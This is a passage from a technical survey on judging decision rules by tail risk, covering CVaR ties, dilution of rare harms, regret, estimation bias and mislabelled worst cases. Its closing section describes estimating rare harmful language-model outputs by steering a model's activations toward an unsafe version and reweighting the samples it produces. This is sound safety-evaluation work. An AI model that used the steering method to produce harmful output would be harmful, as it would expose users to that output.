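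They solve this by combining the priors instead. If the expert who favours *a* gives the first context a weight of 0.9, and the expert who favours *b* gives it 0.1, the average prior gives it 0.5. Under that prior, *d* has the lowest mean risk, so the committee would choose it.

They also prove that any method satisfying a consistency condition must take a similar form. The condition is that if two separate groups of experts each form a combined prior, and both priors favour one model over another, the prior for all the experts together must too. The only methods that satisfy this give each expert a fixed weight and a rank, and average the priors of the highest-ranked experts present.

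The method needs one definite prior for each model, although several priors may favour the same model. In the example, *a* has the lowest average whenever the first context's weight is above 2/3. If the expert who favours *a* counts three times as much as the other, and their priors on the first context are 0.9 and 0.1, the combined weight is 0.7 and the committee chooses *a*. If the first expert's prior were 0.75, which also favours *a*, the combined weight would be about 0.59 and the committee would choose *d*. The experts therefore have to report their priors as well as their preferred models.

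### Ties under CVaR and how to break them

At α = 0.02, the tail contains only the clinic, so h2 and h3 have the same CVaR even though h2 dominates h3. An evaluator who looked only at this CVaR could therefore choose h3.

Because CVaR is monotonic, at least one of the hypotheses with the lowest CVaR in a finite list is on the Pareto front. Any others tied for the lowest CVaR are guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal. Grand-Clément describes the same problem for policies chosen by their worst case. If two policies earn rewards of (1, 1) and (1, 2) in two scenarios, their worst cases are equal even though the second dominates the first.

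*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends comparing such tied solutions outside the worst case, because one may be better in some scenario and no worse in any. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) reports that most solution methods for two-stage problems, in which some decisions can wait until more is known, focus only on worst-case optimality. In its facility-location example, solutions that were also Pareto-efficient could perform significantly better outside the worst case.

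One repair is to add a small share of the mean, which gives every context some influence. With 99% CVaR at α = 0.02 and 1% mean, h2 scores 4.971 and h3 scores 4.980. Another is to choose lexicographically, minimizing CVaR first and using the mean only to break ties. Grand-Clément's repair for the worst case works the same way, with the sum over scenarios as the tie-breaker. Either repair guarantees a Pareto-optimal choice, because any hypothesis that dominated the chosen one would have a lower mean and a CVaR no higher, so it would have been chosen instead.

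The 99-to-1 mixture and lexicographic tie-breaking can select different rules when the CVaRs are close but not equal. Suppose one rule has a CVaR of 5.00 and a mean of 3.00, and another has a CVaR of 5.01 and a mean of 1.00. The mixture selects the second rule, accepting slightly more tail risk for a much lower mean, whereas lexicographic tie-breaking selects the first. Estimated CVaRs are rarely exactly equal, so strict lexicographic tie-breaking would seldom use the mean. An evaluator who treats close values as ties has to choose a tolerance, which again allows some tail risk to be traded for a lower mean.

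### When one hypothesis is best everywhere

The choice of aggregator does not matter if one hypothesis has the lowest risk in every context. Any aggregator whose score never falls when the risk in a context rises will give that hypothesis the lowest score, although others may tie with it.

Such a hypothesis may exist if the rule can depend on the context. Using h1 in the city and h2 at the clinic gives (1, 5), which dominates all four rules in the running example. Using *a* in its good context and *b* in the other gives (1, 1), much better than the coin. Whoever applies the rule must know the context at the time and be free to treat contexts differently.

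More capacity can have a similar effect. Hu, Xian and colleagues show that if the shared layer of their network has at least as many units as there are tasks, the front shrinks to a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. Their result concerns training losses, though, and two models that fit the training data equally well can still differ on new patients.

Słowik and Bottou advise engineers to find the best achievable performance for each group separately before training a shared model. If the lowest achievable risk for the clinic alone is unacceptable, no way of combining the contexts will bring it down, and the engineer needs better data or a different type of model.

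### Dominance across tail shares

Singh and colleagues also define a kind of dominance that compares hypotheses by their CVaR at each tail share instead of their risk in each context. When the comparison covers every tail share, this is second-order stochastic dominance with at least one strict difference. A hypothesis is *C-Pareto optimal* if no other hypothesis dominates it in this way.

Every C-Pareto-optimal hypothesis is also on the ordinary front, but h4 is on the front without being C-Pareto optimal, because h2 dominates it across tail shares. A model with the lowest CVaR at some tail share is guaranteed to be C-Pareto optimal only if no other model ties with it, a condition that Singh and colleagues omit when they remark on this property. For example, h3 ties for the lowest CVaR at α = 0.02, but h2 dominates it.

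They use this idea to let a model's operator choose the tail share after training. An engineer may not know whether a doctor will want good average performance or protection against the worst case, so their model takes the tail share as an extra input and can make different predictions for different values of it. They considered letting the doctor choose the weight of each domain instead, but thought these weights would be hard to interpret and might lead doctors to favour the easiest domains.

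During training, the algorithm samples several tail shares and calculates the gradient of the CVaR objective for each, the direction in which that objective rises fastest. It then finds the shortest vector that is a weighted average of these gradients. If this vector is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every sampled objective. When it reaches zero, no such step is available and training stops. The vector is zero for any C-Pareto-optimal model, but it can also be zero for a model that is not C-Pareto optimal.

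Singh and colleagues measured performance by *maximum regret*, a model's largest regret over all tail shares. Its regret at each tail share is its CVaR minus that of a model trained for that tail share. If h1 and h2 are the only options, the maximum regret is 35 for h1, at tail shares of 0.02 or less, and 0.28 for h2, at α = 1. Regret can be far larger at small tail shares, as in this example, so cautious models tend to do better on this measure.

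Their synthetic data came from 250 training domains and 250 test domains. A single input predicted the outcome, with a slope near 1 in some domains and near −1 in others. A second dataset recorded hourly bicycle rentals, with the four seasons of one year used for training and the next year for testing. The table compares their method with models trained for one fixed tail share, and with a model that, like theirs, takes the tail share as an input but trains on tail shares drawn uniformly. On the synthetic data, these two comparisons come from separate experiments.

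| Maximum regret | Trained for the average | Trained for the worst case | Tail share as input, uniform training | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, against fixed models | 6.18 | 2.01 | – | 0.87 |
| Synthetic, against adjustable models | – | – | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Bicycle rentals | 4.81 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Much of the improvement over the average-trained model comes from letting the user adjust the tail share, and the special training algorithm adds a smaller gain. Singh and colleagues prove that if one adjustable model can be optimal at every tail share, training with any distribution that covers all tail shares will in principle produce such a model. Their algorithm should therefore help mainly when the model can't be optimal at every tail share or training doesn't find the optimum. On the bicycle data, their model beat the models trained specifically for small tail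 shares. They suggest this is because CVaR discards data from low-risk domains, while an adjustable model can still learn from that data through nearby tail shares.

In a test with coloured digits, seven of the ten training environments had red almost always indicating the same class. A model trained on average risk was right 96.1% of the time in a test environment where this pattern held perfectly, and 28.3% of the time where it was reversed. The model from Singh and colleagues scored 95.8% and 70.3%, but it used a low-caution setting of the tail share in the first environment and a high-caution one in the second. The two scores therefore don't describe the risk profile of a single hypothesis, and a user would need some idea of the environment to get both. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that users may struggle to state their level of caution, and that training for many tail shares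 takes more computation.

Comparing CVaR at every tail share reveals concentrated harm, since h1's low mean cannot offset its CVaR of 40 at small tail shares. But like any form of stochastic dominance, this comparison does not show which contexts are harmed. The fair coin dominates *a* because its CVaR is 5.5 at every tail share, while *a*'s is higher at every tail share below 1. Yet switching from *a* to the coin raises the risk in the first context from 1 to 5.5.

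A doctor at the rural clinic who chose a small tail share would face the same limitation. That setting prioritizes reducing risk in the training domains where the model's risk is highest, and those may be nothing like the clinic.

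## Harms that conditional value-at-risk can also hide

### Harms much rarer than the tail share

CVaR averages over the worst α of the Q-weight, so a harm confined to a much smaller share barely changes it. Suppose a rule has the same risks as h2 except in one context in a million, where it causes a harm of 1,000. At α = 0.05, that context makes up one fifty-thousandth of the tail, so the harm raises CVaR only from 3.20 to about 3.22. If the rule also had a risk of 1.96 instead of 2 in the common context, its CVaR would be lower than h2's.

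*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses CVaR to protect subgroups, but its guarantee covers only subgroups with a share of at least α. The bound for smaller sets of contexts is too loose to help here, because a CVaR of 3.22 at α = 0.05 allows a risk of up to 161,000 in a context with a weight of one in a million.

An evaluator could choose a smaller tail share. At α = 0.000001 the rule's CVaR would be 1,000, but the score would then exclude every other context, and estimating the risk in so small a share takes a lot of data.

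Another remedy is to set a separate limit for each context. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) studies treatment plans that keep expected harm within a budget. It notes that a budget for the whole population can leave one subgroup at substantial risk if others face less, and it proposes giving each subgroup its own budget. With a limit of 100 in every context, the rule above would violate that limit no matter how rare its bad context was.

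A context with zero weight adds nothing to CVaR at any α or to the worst-case score. A ceiling can cover such a context only if someone has listed it.

### Merging and splitting contexts

The evaluator also decides where to draw the boundaries between contexts. Suppose a regional report merges the clinic with city patients who account for another 8% of the weight. The merged context has a weight of 0.10, and h1's risk there is (0.02 × 40 + 0.08 × 1) ÷ 0.10 = 8.8. This context fills the whole tail at α = 0.05, so h1's CVaR falls from 16.6 to 8.8 although no patient's risk has changed. The CVaR of h2 falls from 3.2 to 2.6.

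The two rules had these same CVaRs at α = 0.10 before the merger. Merging the clinic into a larger context of weight w has the same effect here as raising the tail share to w. So h2 keeps the lower CVaR until the merged context reaches the switching level, 72% of the weight. If the evaluator merges all the contexts, CVaR equals the mean at every tail share, and h1 has the lower score again.

Merging contexts never raises CVaR, which is the highest mean risk under any permitted reweighting of the contexts. Any permitted reweighting of the merged contexts can be reproduced before the merger by multiplying the weight of each part by the factor applied to the whole. The separate contexts also allow other reweightings, so CVaR before the merger is at least as high.

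*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves this rule for a policy's effects on individuals, where the coarser contexts are groups of people with the same recorded characteristics. A footnote extends it to every coherent measure, but the extension also requires the measure to depend only on the distribution of risks. For example, a measure that counts only the city's risk is coherent, but merging the city with the clinic raises h1's score from 1 to 1.78.

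Separate breakdowns by two attributes can hide a subgroup in the same way. For example, a model might have a risk of 10 for female patients over 50 and male patients aged 50 or under, and 0 for everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the average risk is 5 for each sex and each age group, so CVaR over either attribute alone is 5. CVaR over the four combinations of sex and age is 10 at α = 0.5. Dentcheva and Tian cite earlier research showing that a model can be fair on each attribute and still be maximally unfair to people in such intersections.

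### Worst-case subpopulations

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a way to search for these groups without listing them in advance. The evaluator chooses some attributes and a minimum size α. Each combination of attribute values is a context, and the score is the CVaR of the context risks. This score covers every subpopulation of size α or larger that the attributes can define. When the attributes are detailed, few patients share a combination, so Li and colleagues first train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes.

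They tested the method on 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can differ tenfold between patients. Errors in predicted doses varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone. They suggested α = 5% because the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up that share of the data. When they used all recorded characteristics as attributes, the loss in the worst 5% was up to six times the average. A simple linear regression did about as well as three alternatives at small tail shares too, so this did not change the choice of model.

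The choice did change for models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, a network trained to rely on patterns that hold across regions had the lowest average loss (2.44). A model adapted from CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, had an average loss of 2.78 but did much better on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had the lower average loss (2.84 against 2.94), and its advantage was larger in Africa (3.08 against 4.46). The tail measure was therefore a better forecast than the average here. Adding the true land-use category to the attributes considerably raised the worst-case losses, in line with the rule about merging.

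Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation. An evaluator sets the highest acceptable loss and calculates how small a subpopulation can be before its average loss might exceed that limit. With a limit of 4 in the running example, the answer is 26% for h1 and 3% for h2, so h2 keeps the average loss within the limit for much smaller groups. But this measure is also subject to dilution, since adding the harm of 1,000 in one context in a million would raise h2's figure only from 3% to 3.05%.

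### Splitting too finely

Treating each patient as a separate context creates two problems, though an evaluator might want to do so if finer contexts can only raise CVaR. Duchi and colleagues point out that the worst individual losses may be high because of random noise, even if the expected loss for such patients is low. Zhai and colleagues showed that, with right-or-wrong losses, CVaR over individual cases also can't reverse a ranking of classifiers by average loss.

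Suppose that half of all patients are in context A, where each has a 10% chance of a harm of 10, and the rest are in context B, where everyone suffers a harm of 2. The context risks are 1 and 2. At α = 0.05, there are three ways to calculate a tail score:

- CVaR over all individual outcomes is 10.
- CVaR over the outcomes within each context, averaged across the two, is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6.
- CVaR over the context risks is 2.

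*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes these three measures. It notes that researchers use the third in fairness research, and that the second requires the full distribution of outcomes for each input, which is seldom known. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proves that the first is never lower than the second. It recommends the first for a decision-maker who faces a stream of cases, because the pooled tail includes both bad luck within a context and contexts where a policy does badly.

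That is a good reason to use the pooled tail when one organisation bears all the losses, but the pooled tail is a poor way to identify the context where a rule works badly. In this example, the worst 5% of outcomes all come from A, although patients in B have twice the expected harm.

### Contexts that fill the tail

A context where every rule does badly can fill the tail and hide how the rules differ in other contexts. Suppose the running example also includes a trauma centre, with a weight of 0.05 and a risk of 50 under every rule. The other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.931 for the common context and 0.019 for the clinic. At α = 0.05 the tail contains only the trauma centre, so every rule has a CVaR of 50.

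The evaluator can restore the difference by subtracting the lowest attainable risk in each context, as Słowik and Bottou suggest for the worst case. The result is a rule's *regret* in that context. Every rule has zero regret at the trauma centre, so the centre is no longer in the tail.

| Rule | Mean risk | CVaR of risk, α = 0.05 | CVaR of regret, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4.19 | 50 | 13.3 |
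| h2 | 4.46 | 50 | 1 |
| h3 | 5.39 | 50 | 2 |
| h4 | 4.50 | 50 | 3.2 |

Using regret would not change the ranking by the mean, because it lowers every rule's mean by the same amount. A larger tail share would also make the rules easier to distinguish by CVaR. At α = 0.10, the CVaR of risk is 32.9 for h1 and 26.6 for h2. But a larger tail share dilutes rare harms more, so adjusting α alone reduces one problem and worsens the other.

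*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example where noise has this effect on the worst case. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its prediction for two settings, and the loss is the squared error. In the first setting the outcome is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the ideal prediction, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25.

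| Prediction | Risk, first setting | Risk, second setting | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case aggregator selects 0.6, which gains 0.03 in the noisy setting but loses 0.21 in the other. Minimising the highest regret selects 0.3.

### What regret costs

To calculate regret, an evaluator must know the lowest attainable risk in each context. The method in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) therefore maintains a separate low-risk model for each distribution, alongside the shared model. A rare context may have too few cases to train such a model well.

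A rule's regret also depends on which other rules are available, including ones that nobody would choose. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with risks (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5 + ε, 0.4) in two settings, where ε is a small positive number. Their highest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 + ε, so minimizing the highest regret selects the second model by a margin of ε. Agarwal and Zhang concede that the third is arguably the right choice, since it is far better in the second setting and almost as good in the first. If we remove the first model, the lowest risk in the first setting rises from 0 to 0.5. The highest regrets become 0.5 for the second model and ε for the third, so the order of these two reverses even though the removed model would not have been chosen. Removing a rule cannot reorder the others under CVaR of risk, because each rule's score depends only on its own risks.

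Low regret also doesn't mean low harm. At the trauma centre, patients face a risk of 50 under every rule, so every rule has zero regret there. If the hospital could leave the decision to a doctor, the evaluator should include that option when calculating the lowest attainable risk.

Choosing training contexts by regret can also leave an agent poorly trained in other contexts. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) studied agents that train in mazes chosen to maximise their regret. Two of the mazes look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides, and the reward is 1 for the correct side and −1 for the wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in each. In ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9 and the agent could reduce it by learning. A method that always trains on the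 highest regret keeps returning to the two ambiguous mazes, so the agent may never learn to solve the others.

Beukman and colleagues propose fixing the agent's behaviour in the highest-regret mazes, minimising the highest regret in the remaining ones, and repeating this until no mazes are left. The worst regret over all mazes never rises during this process. An evaluator could similarly set aside contexts where nothing can improve and calculate CVaR over the rest.

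*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) points out that subtracting a fixed reference from the error in each context does not always remove the noise. A prediction rule's average squared error in a context is the square of its average error plus the variance of its errors. Subtracting a fixed reference removes noise that is the same for every rule. But if the inputs are noisier in some hospitals than in others, the variance can depend on how heavily a rule relies on those inputs, and no fixed reference will remove that variance.

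Londschien's alternative is to apply the tail measure only to the first part:

average variance + γ × CVaR_α(squared average error).

A context now enters the tail because a rule is systematically wrong there, not because of random scatter alone. γ controls how large a shift the rule must withstand. In one example, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. An older method that averages the squared errors needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, which also makes it guard against unnecessarily large shifts in every other direction. With α = 0.1, the CVaR version covers the rare shifts with γ = 1.

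Londschien proves an exact worst-case guarantee for this method, assuming a linear model of how contexts differ. But the guarantee uses the average noise level across contexts, so it does not limit the actual risk in an unusually noisy context. Patients there still suffer the harm caused by the noise, so the method is better suited to choosing a rule than to reporting how safe that rule is.

### Who is harmed

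Like stochastic dominance, CVaR does not show which contexts bear the risks. In the earlier example, replacing rule *a* with rule *b* changes the risks in two equally weighted contexts from (1, 10) to (10, 1), but the mean and the CVaR at every level stay the same.

An evaluator can detect this by applying CVaR to the change in each context's risk. For the switch from *a* to *b* the changes are +9 and −9, so the CVaR of the change is 9 at α = 0.5. This makes the current rule the benchmark. In the original running example, switching from h2 to h1 gives a CVaR of 13.4 at α = 0.05, because risk rises at the clinic. Switching from h1 to h2 gives a CVaR of 1, because risk rises slightly for the city patients. Both scores are positive, so a hospital that rejected every change with a positive score would keep whichever rule it already had.

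An evaluator can measure how a new rule changes a context's risk by testing the old and new rules on different patients from that context. Its effect on a single person can't be measured this way, because nobody can observe the same person's outcome under both rules. In an example from *Treatment Effect Risk*, outcomes under the two rules follow bell curves with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. If each person's two outcomes are perfectly correlated, the change affects nobody, but if they are perfectly negatively correlated, the worst-affected tenth lose 3.5 units on average. An experiment that gives each person only one of the rules would produce the same data in both cases. Some people could lose even if the new rule shifted the whole distribution of outcomes upwards.

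In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) asks what fraction of people would have a good outcome under the old policy and a bad one under the new, when outcomes can only be good or bad. If each person's two outcomes were independent tosses of a fair coin, the average effect would be zero, but a quarter of people would be worse off under the new policy. If we knew only that half of people had good outcomes under each policy, the fraction harmed could be anything from zero to a half.

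Grouping people by recorded characteristics can narrow that range. In each group, the fraction harmed is at least the fall in the success rate, if there is one, and at most the old success rate or the new failure rate, whichever is lower. If the success rate falls from 70% to 30% in one half of the population and rises from 30% to 70% in the other, the overall rate stays at 50%, but at least 20% of the whole population must be worse off.

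Kallus applied both methods to a French experiment on counselling for unemployed people, to assess replacing a privately run programme with a public one. The change raised the estimated share of people in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). After accounting for many personal characteristics, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative in some subgroup that made up 56% of the population, although not everyone in that subgroup would necessarily lose. In the second analysis, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero without the characteristics and positive with them, which is evidence that the change would harm some people.

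The result depended heavily on the choice of characteristics. When the first method used only age, leaving school early, African origin and living in the Paris region, it detected no significant risk. A lower bound of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the available characteristics may be too coarse. A positive bound does not identify the individuals who would be harmed, but an evaluator can look at groups whose average outcome gets worse.

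### Stretching the risk scale

Changing the unit of risk does not alter a ranking by the mean or CVaR, but stretching some parts of the risk scale more than others can. The table scores h1 and h2 on their original two-context risks and on two other scales. One squares every risk, and the other is a four-point severity scale that records risks of 1, 2, 5 and 40 as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each cell gives the score for h1, then h2.

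| Scale | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 | 95% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.78, 2.06 | 16.6, 3.2 | 1, 2 | 40, 5 |
| Squared | 32.98, 4.42 | 640.6, 12.4 | 1, 4 | 1,600, 25 |
| Four-point | 1.06, 2.02 | 2.2, 2.4 | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |

Squaring the risks reverses the ranking by the mean because it makes the clinic's harm larger relative to the city's. The four-point scale reverses the ranking by CVaR because it reduces the 35-unit gap at the clinic to a single step, the same size as the gap in the city. The quantile and the worst case are each a single risk from the profile, and all three scales put the risks in the same order, so these two measures rank the rules the same way on every scale.

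A severity scale with evenly spaced grades can therefore hide a catastrophe even when risk is summarized with a tail measure. An evaluator can check how much this matters by finding the score at which the order changes. With the other three risks unchanged, h1 and h2 have equal CVaRs at α = 0.05 when h1's clinic risk is 6.5, and equal means when it is 54. An evaluator using CVaR would therefore still choose h2 despite a large error in the recorded figure of 40, but one using the mean would switch from h1 to h2 after a moderate increase in that figure.

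The quantile and the worst case lose this protection if the individual losses are stretched before they are averaged within each context. Suppose every patient at one clinic suffers a harm of 11, while at another clinic one patient in ten suffers a harm of 100 and the rest suffer none. The context risks are 11 and 10. Squaring the individual harms before averaging changes them to 121 and 1,000, which reverses their order.

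## Estimating the risk of rare contexts from limited data

The comparisons so far have treated the risk in each context as known, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate it, and a tail measure uses only a small part of the data. When there are too many contexts to list, such as every question a user might ask a chatbot, the usual approach is to sample n contexts from Q, estimate the risk in each, and average the αn highest estimates. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) describes this procedure for financial portfolios, where the contexts are market scenarios.

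### How few contexts inform the tail

With n = 901 sampled contexts and α = 0.05, αn is 45.05, so the estimate averages the 45 worst contexts and a twentieth of the 46th. The other 855 affect only where the cut-off falls. At α = 0.01, about nine contexts determine the result.

Suppose that 2% of contexts resemble the rural clinic and the rest resemble the city, and that the evaluator measures the risk in each sampled context exactly. A sample of 901 contexts contains 18 clinics on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. If a sample contains K ≤ 45 clinics, the estimated CVaR of h1 is 1 + 39K/45.05. The true value is 16.6, but most samples give estimates between 9 and 24. The estimated mean usually lies between 1.4 and 2.1.

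Ranking the two rules by CVaR is easier than estimating either CVaR. h2 has the lower estimated CVaR whenever the sample contains at least two clinics, which is almost certain. The rules' means are much closer together, and about 4% of samples contain enough clinics (26 or more) to rank them wrongly. CVaR can therefore rank the rules more reliably than the mean, even though its estimates are noisier.

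This reliability depends on the sample containing some clinics. A sample of n contexts misses a context of weight q with probability (1 − q)^n. If the evaluator drew only 50 contexts, they would have a 36% chance of finding no clinics, and the estimated CVaRs would then be 1 for h1 and 2 for h2. The table gives the corresponding figures for 901 contexts.

| Weight of the context | Expected number in the sample | Chance that none appears |
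|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 | 1 in 80 million |
| 0.005 | 4.5 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 91% |

An evaluator needs about 3/q samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a context with probability q at least once. With fewer samples, the evaluator cannot tell a missed context from one with zero probability.

Small samples also tend to give a CVaR that is too low, even when every measurement is exact. The evaluator chooses the threshold that minimises the formula on the sample, and the resulting minimum is on average below the minimum for the whole population. With 50 contexts, the estimated CVaR of h1 averages 15.7, compared with the true value of 16.6.

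### How noise inflates an estimated tail

Errors in the individual context risks push the estimate the other way. The worst estimates come partly from contexts where the risk is high and partly from contexts where the measurement happened to come out too high. Suppose that a rule has an error rate of 10% in every context, so that its true CVaR is 0.10 at any tail share. With a very large sample of contexts, an evaluator would get these results at α = 0.05:

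| Cases tested per context | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A second rule with an error rate of 12% in every context, tested on 1,000 cases per context, would have an estimated CVaR of about 0.14. If the evaluator had tested the first rule on only 100 cases per context, the second rule would rank above it despite being worse in every context.

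With one case per context, the evaluator is calculating CVaR over individual outcomes rather than over contexts. According to *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, this is standard practice in risk-averse machine learning. *SHARP* (2026) compares language models by CVaR at α = 0.05 over a fixed set of prompts and samples one output per prompt, so its scores reflect both differences between prompts and chance variation in a model's answers.

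Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out the size of the inflation. Noise that averages to zero leaves the mean risk unchanged but spreads the estimates out. The true risks thus have second-order dominance over the noisy ones, and noise never lowers CVaR at any tail share. If the true risks vary smoothly across contexts, the inflation is approximately

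f σ² ÷ (2αN),

where N is the number of cases per context, σ² is the variance of a single case's loss in contexts near the cut-off, and f is the density of context risks there. (Gordy and Juneja's final formula leaves out the α, but their derivation divides by it.) Testing every rule on the same number of cases makes the comparison fairer, but a rule with more variable outcomes near its cut-off can still have its CVaR inflated more.

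Because the inflation is proportional to 1/N, an evaluator can estimate and subtract it. An estimate based on half of the cases in each context has twice the inflation, so doubling the full estimate and subtracting the half-sample estimate cancels it. This is a form of the jackknife, a general method for reducing bias that Gordy and Juneja apply to nested simulation. The method would work less well for the rule in the table. That rule's true risks are all equal, so its inflation falls only by a factor of about three for each tenfold increase in cases.

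Testing many cases in many contexts requires a large budget, since 1,000 cases in each of 1,000 contexts makes a million tests. Gordy and Juneja show that, for large budgets, the best number of contexts grows with the square of the number of cases per context. An evaluator with eight times the budget should therefore sample four times as many contexts and test twice as many cases in each. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) calls the bias a critical factor in accuracy for the related problem of estimating how often a risk exceeds a limit.

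The same bias affects studies of fairness. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. For example, the variance of the measured group scores exceeds the true variance by the average sampling variance of those scores. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds more noise, so its intervals can miss the true value far too often. Lum and colleagues subtract the effects of both sources of noise. On the Adult income data, some differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer did after the correction. Some groups in that dataset, defined by race and sex, had fewer than 50 members. Dropping such groups would reduce the noise but also remove the people an evaluator may most need to check.

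### Heavy tails and the sensitivity of the cut-off

Estimation is harder still when a few losses are enormous, because a sample may contain none of them. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied how quickly an estimated CVaR then approaches the true one. They assume that losses are non-negative and that the average of loss^(1+λ) is at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. A smaller λ allows heavier tails. For one fixed hypothesis and n independent observations, the estimate exceeds the true CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

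(2/α) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × (log(2/δ) ÷ n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

They also prove that no learning method can improve on this dependence on α and n without stronger assumptions. A missed context illustrates why. A context of weight 1/n has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, and the assumption allows its loss to be as high as (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)). Its weight times this loss, divided by α, is M^(1/(1+λ)) × n^(−λ/(1+λ)) ÷ α, which has the same form as the bound.

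When the losses have finite variance (λ = 1), halving the error takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much at λ = 0.5 and 32 times as much at λ = 0.25.

Corrupted data limit the accuracy of the estimate, however large the sample. If a share ε of the observations is corrupt, the error bound gains a term proportional to (Mε)^(λ/(1+λ)) ÷ α. At λ = 1, reducing the corruption from 1% to 0.25% only halves this term. The estimator that achieves the bound splits the data into blocks, caps extreme losses, averages within each block and takes the median of the averages. Mulumudi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator is not directly practical for models with many parameters.

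CVaR also depends on a cut-off that the evaluator estimates from the same data. If many observations lie near the cut-off, errors in its position add only a small term of order (log n)/n to the error in CVaR. If almost none do, a tiny change in the data can move the cut-off a long way, as when h1's quantile jumps from 1 to 40. CVaR may hardly change, but the trained model can, because the cut-off determines which cases influence training.

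Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one of two hypotheses has the strictly lower true CVaR, yet adding or removing a single observation can reverse the choice between them. The probability of drawing such a fragile sample falls no faster than about n^(−λ), apart from logarithmic factors. Under equally heavy tails, a single huge loss can also reverse a ranking by the mean, so the contrast they draw between CVaR and the mean is weaker than it sounds. CVaR does, however, magnify the effect of that loss by a factor of 1/α.

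### When the worst cases are mislabelled

The highest losses in a dataset sometimes come from errors in the data. A model that correctly recognises a healthy patient will have a high loss if someone has recorded the patient as ill, and training on CVaR will then push the model to reproduce the mistake. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. Training on tail losses gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. After they removed the 1,000 cases with the highest losses from the 5,049 in the training set, tail training became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, it got worse again, while ordinary training was only slightly affected.

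The proposed remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch of training data and applies the tail measure to the rest. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group on COMPAS and two larger datasets, one of celebrity photographs and one of online comments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
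| CelebA (photographs) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on plain CVaR on all three datasets, although the gain on COMPAS was small. But the researchers used group labels in the validation data to select the best models, and found no satisfactory way to select them without those labels.

Discarding the worst cases can also remove the people CVaR is supposed to protect. In the running example, dropping the worst 2% would remove every clinic patient, leaving h1 with a CVaR of 1 and h2 with a CVaR of 2. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so dropping the worst 1% could in principle remove all of it. In one set of CelebA experiments, accuracy for the worst-off group was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell at larger values. A high loss alone does not show whether a case is mislabelled or unusually hard, so someone has to examine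 the cases.

### Importance sampling from an unsafe model

Language models are an extreme case of the sampling problem, because they answer billions of queries a day and may give a harmful answer to a particular query only once in thousands of attempts. In April 2026, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, introduced a way to measure such probabilities with few samples. The randomness is over outputs. The query stays fixed while the model generates different answers, so the method estimates the risk in one context and does not involve Q. It has four steps:

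1. Make an unsafe version of the model. The researchers calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of it while the model generates text.
2. Bring this version closer to the original, for instance by letting the original model take over after the first few words. A search picks the settings expected to give the least noisy estimates.
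3. Sample answers from the unsafe version and have another AI model judge which are harmful.
4. Multiply each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Add these up and divide by the total number of answers.

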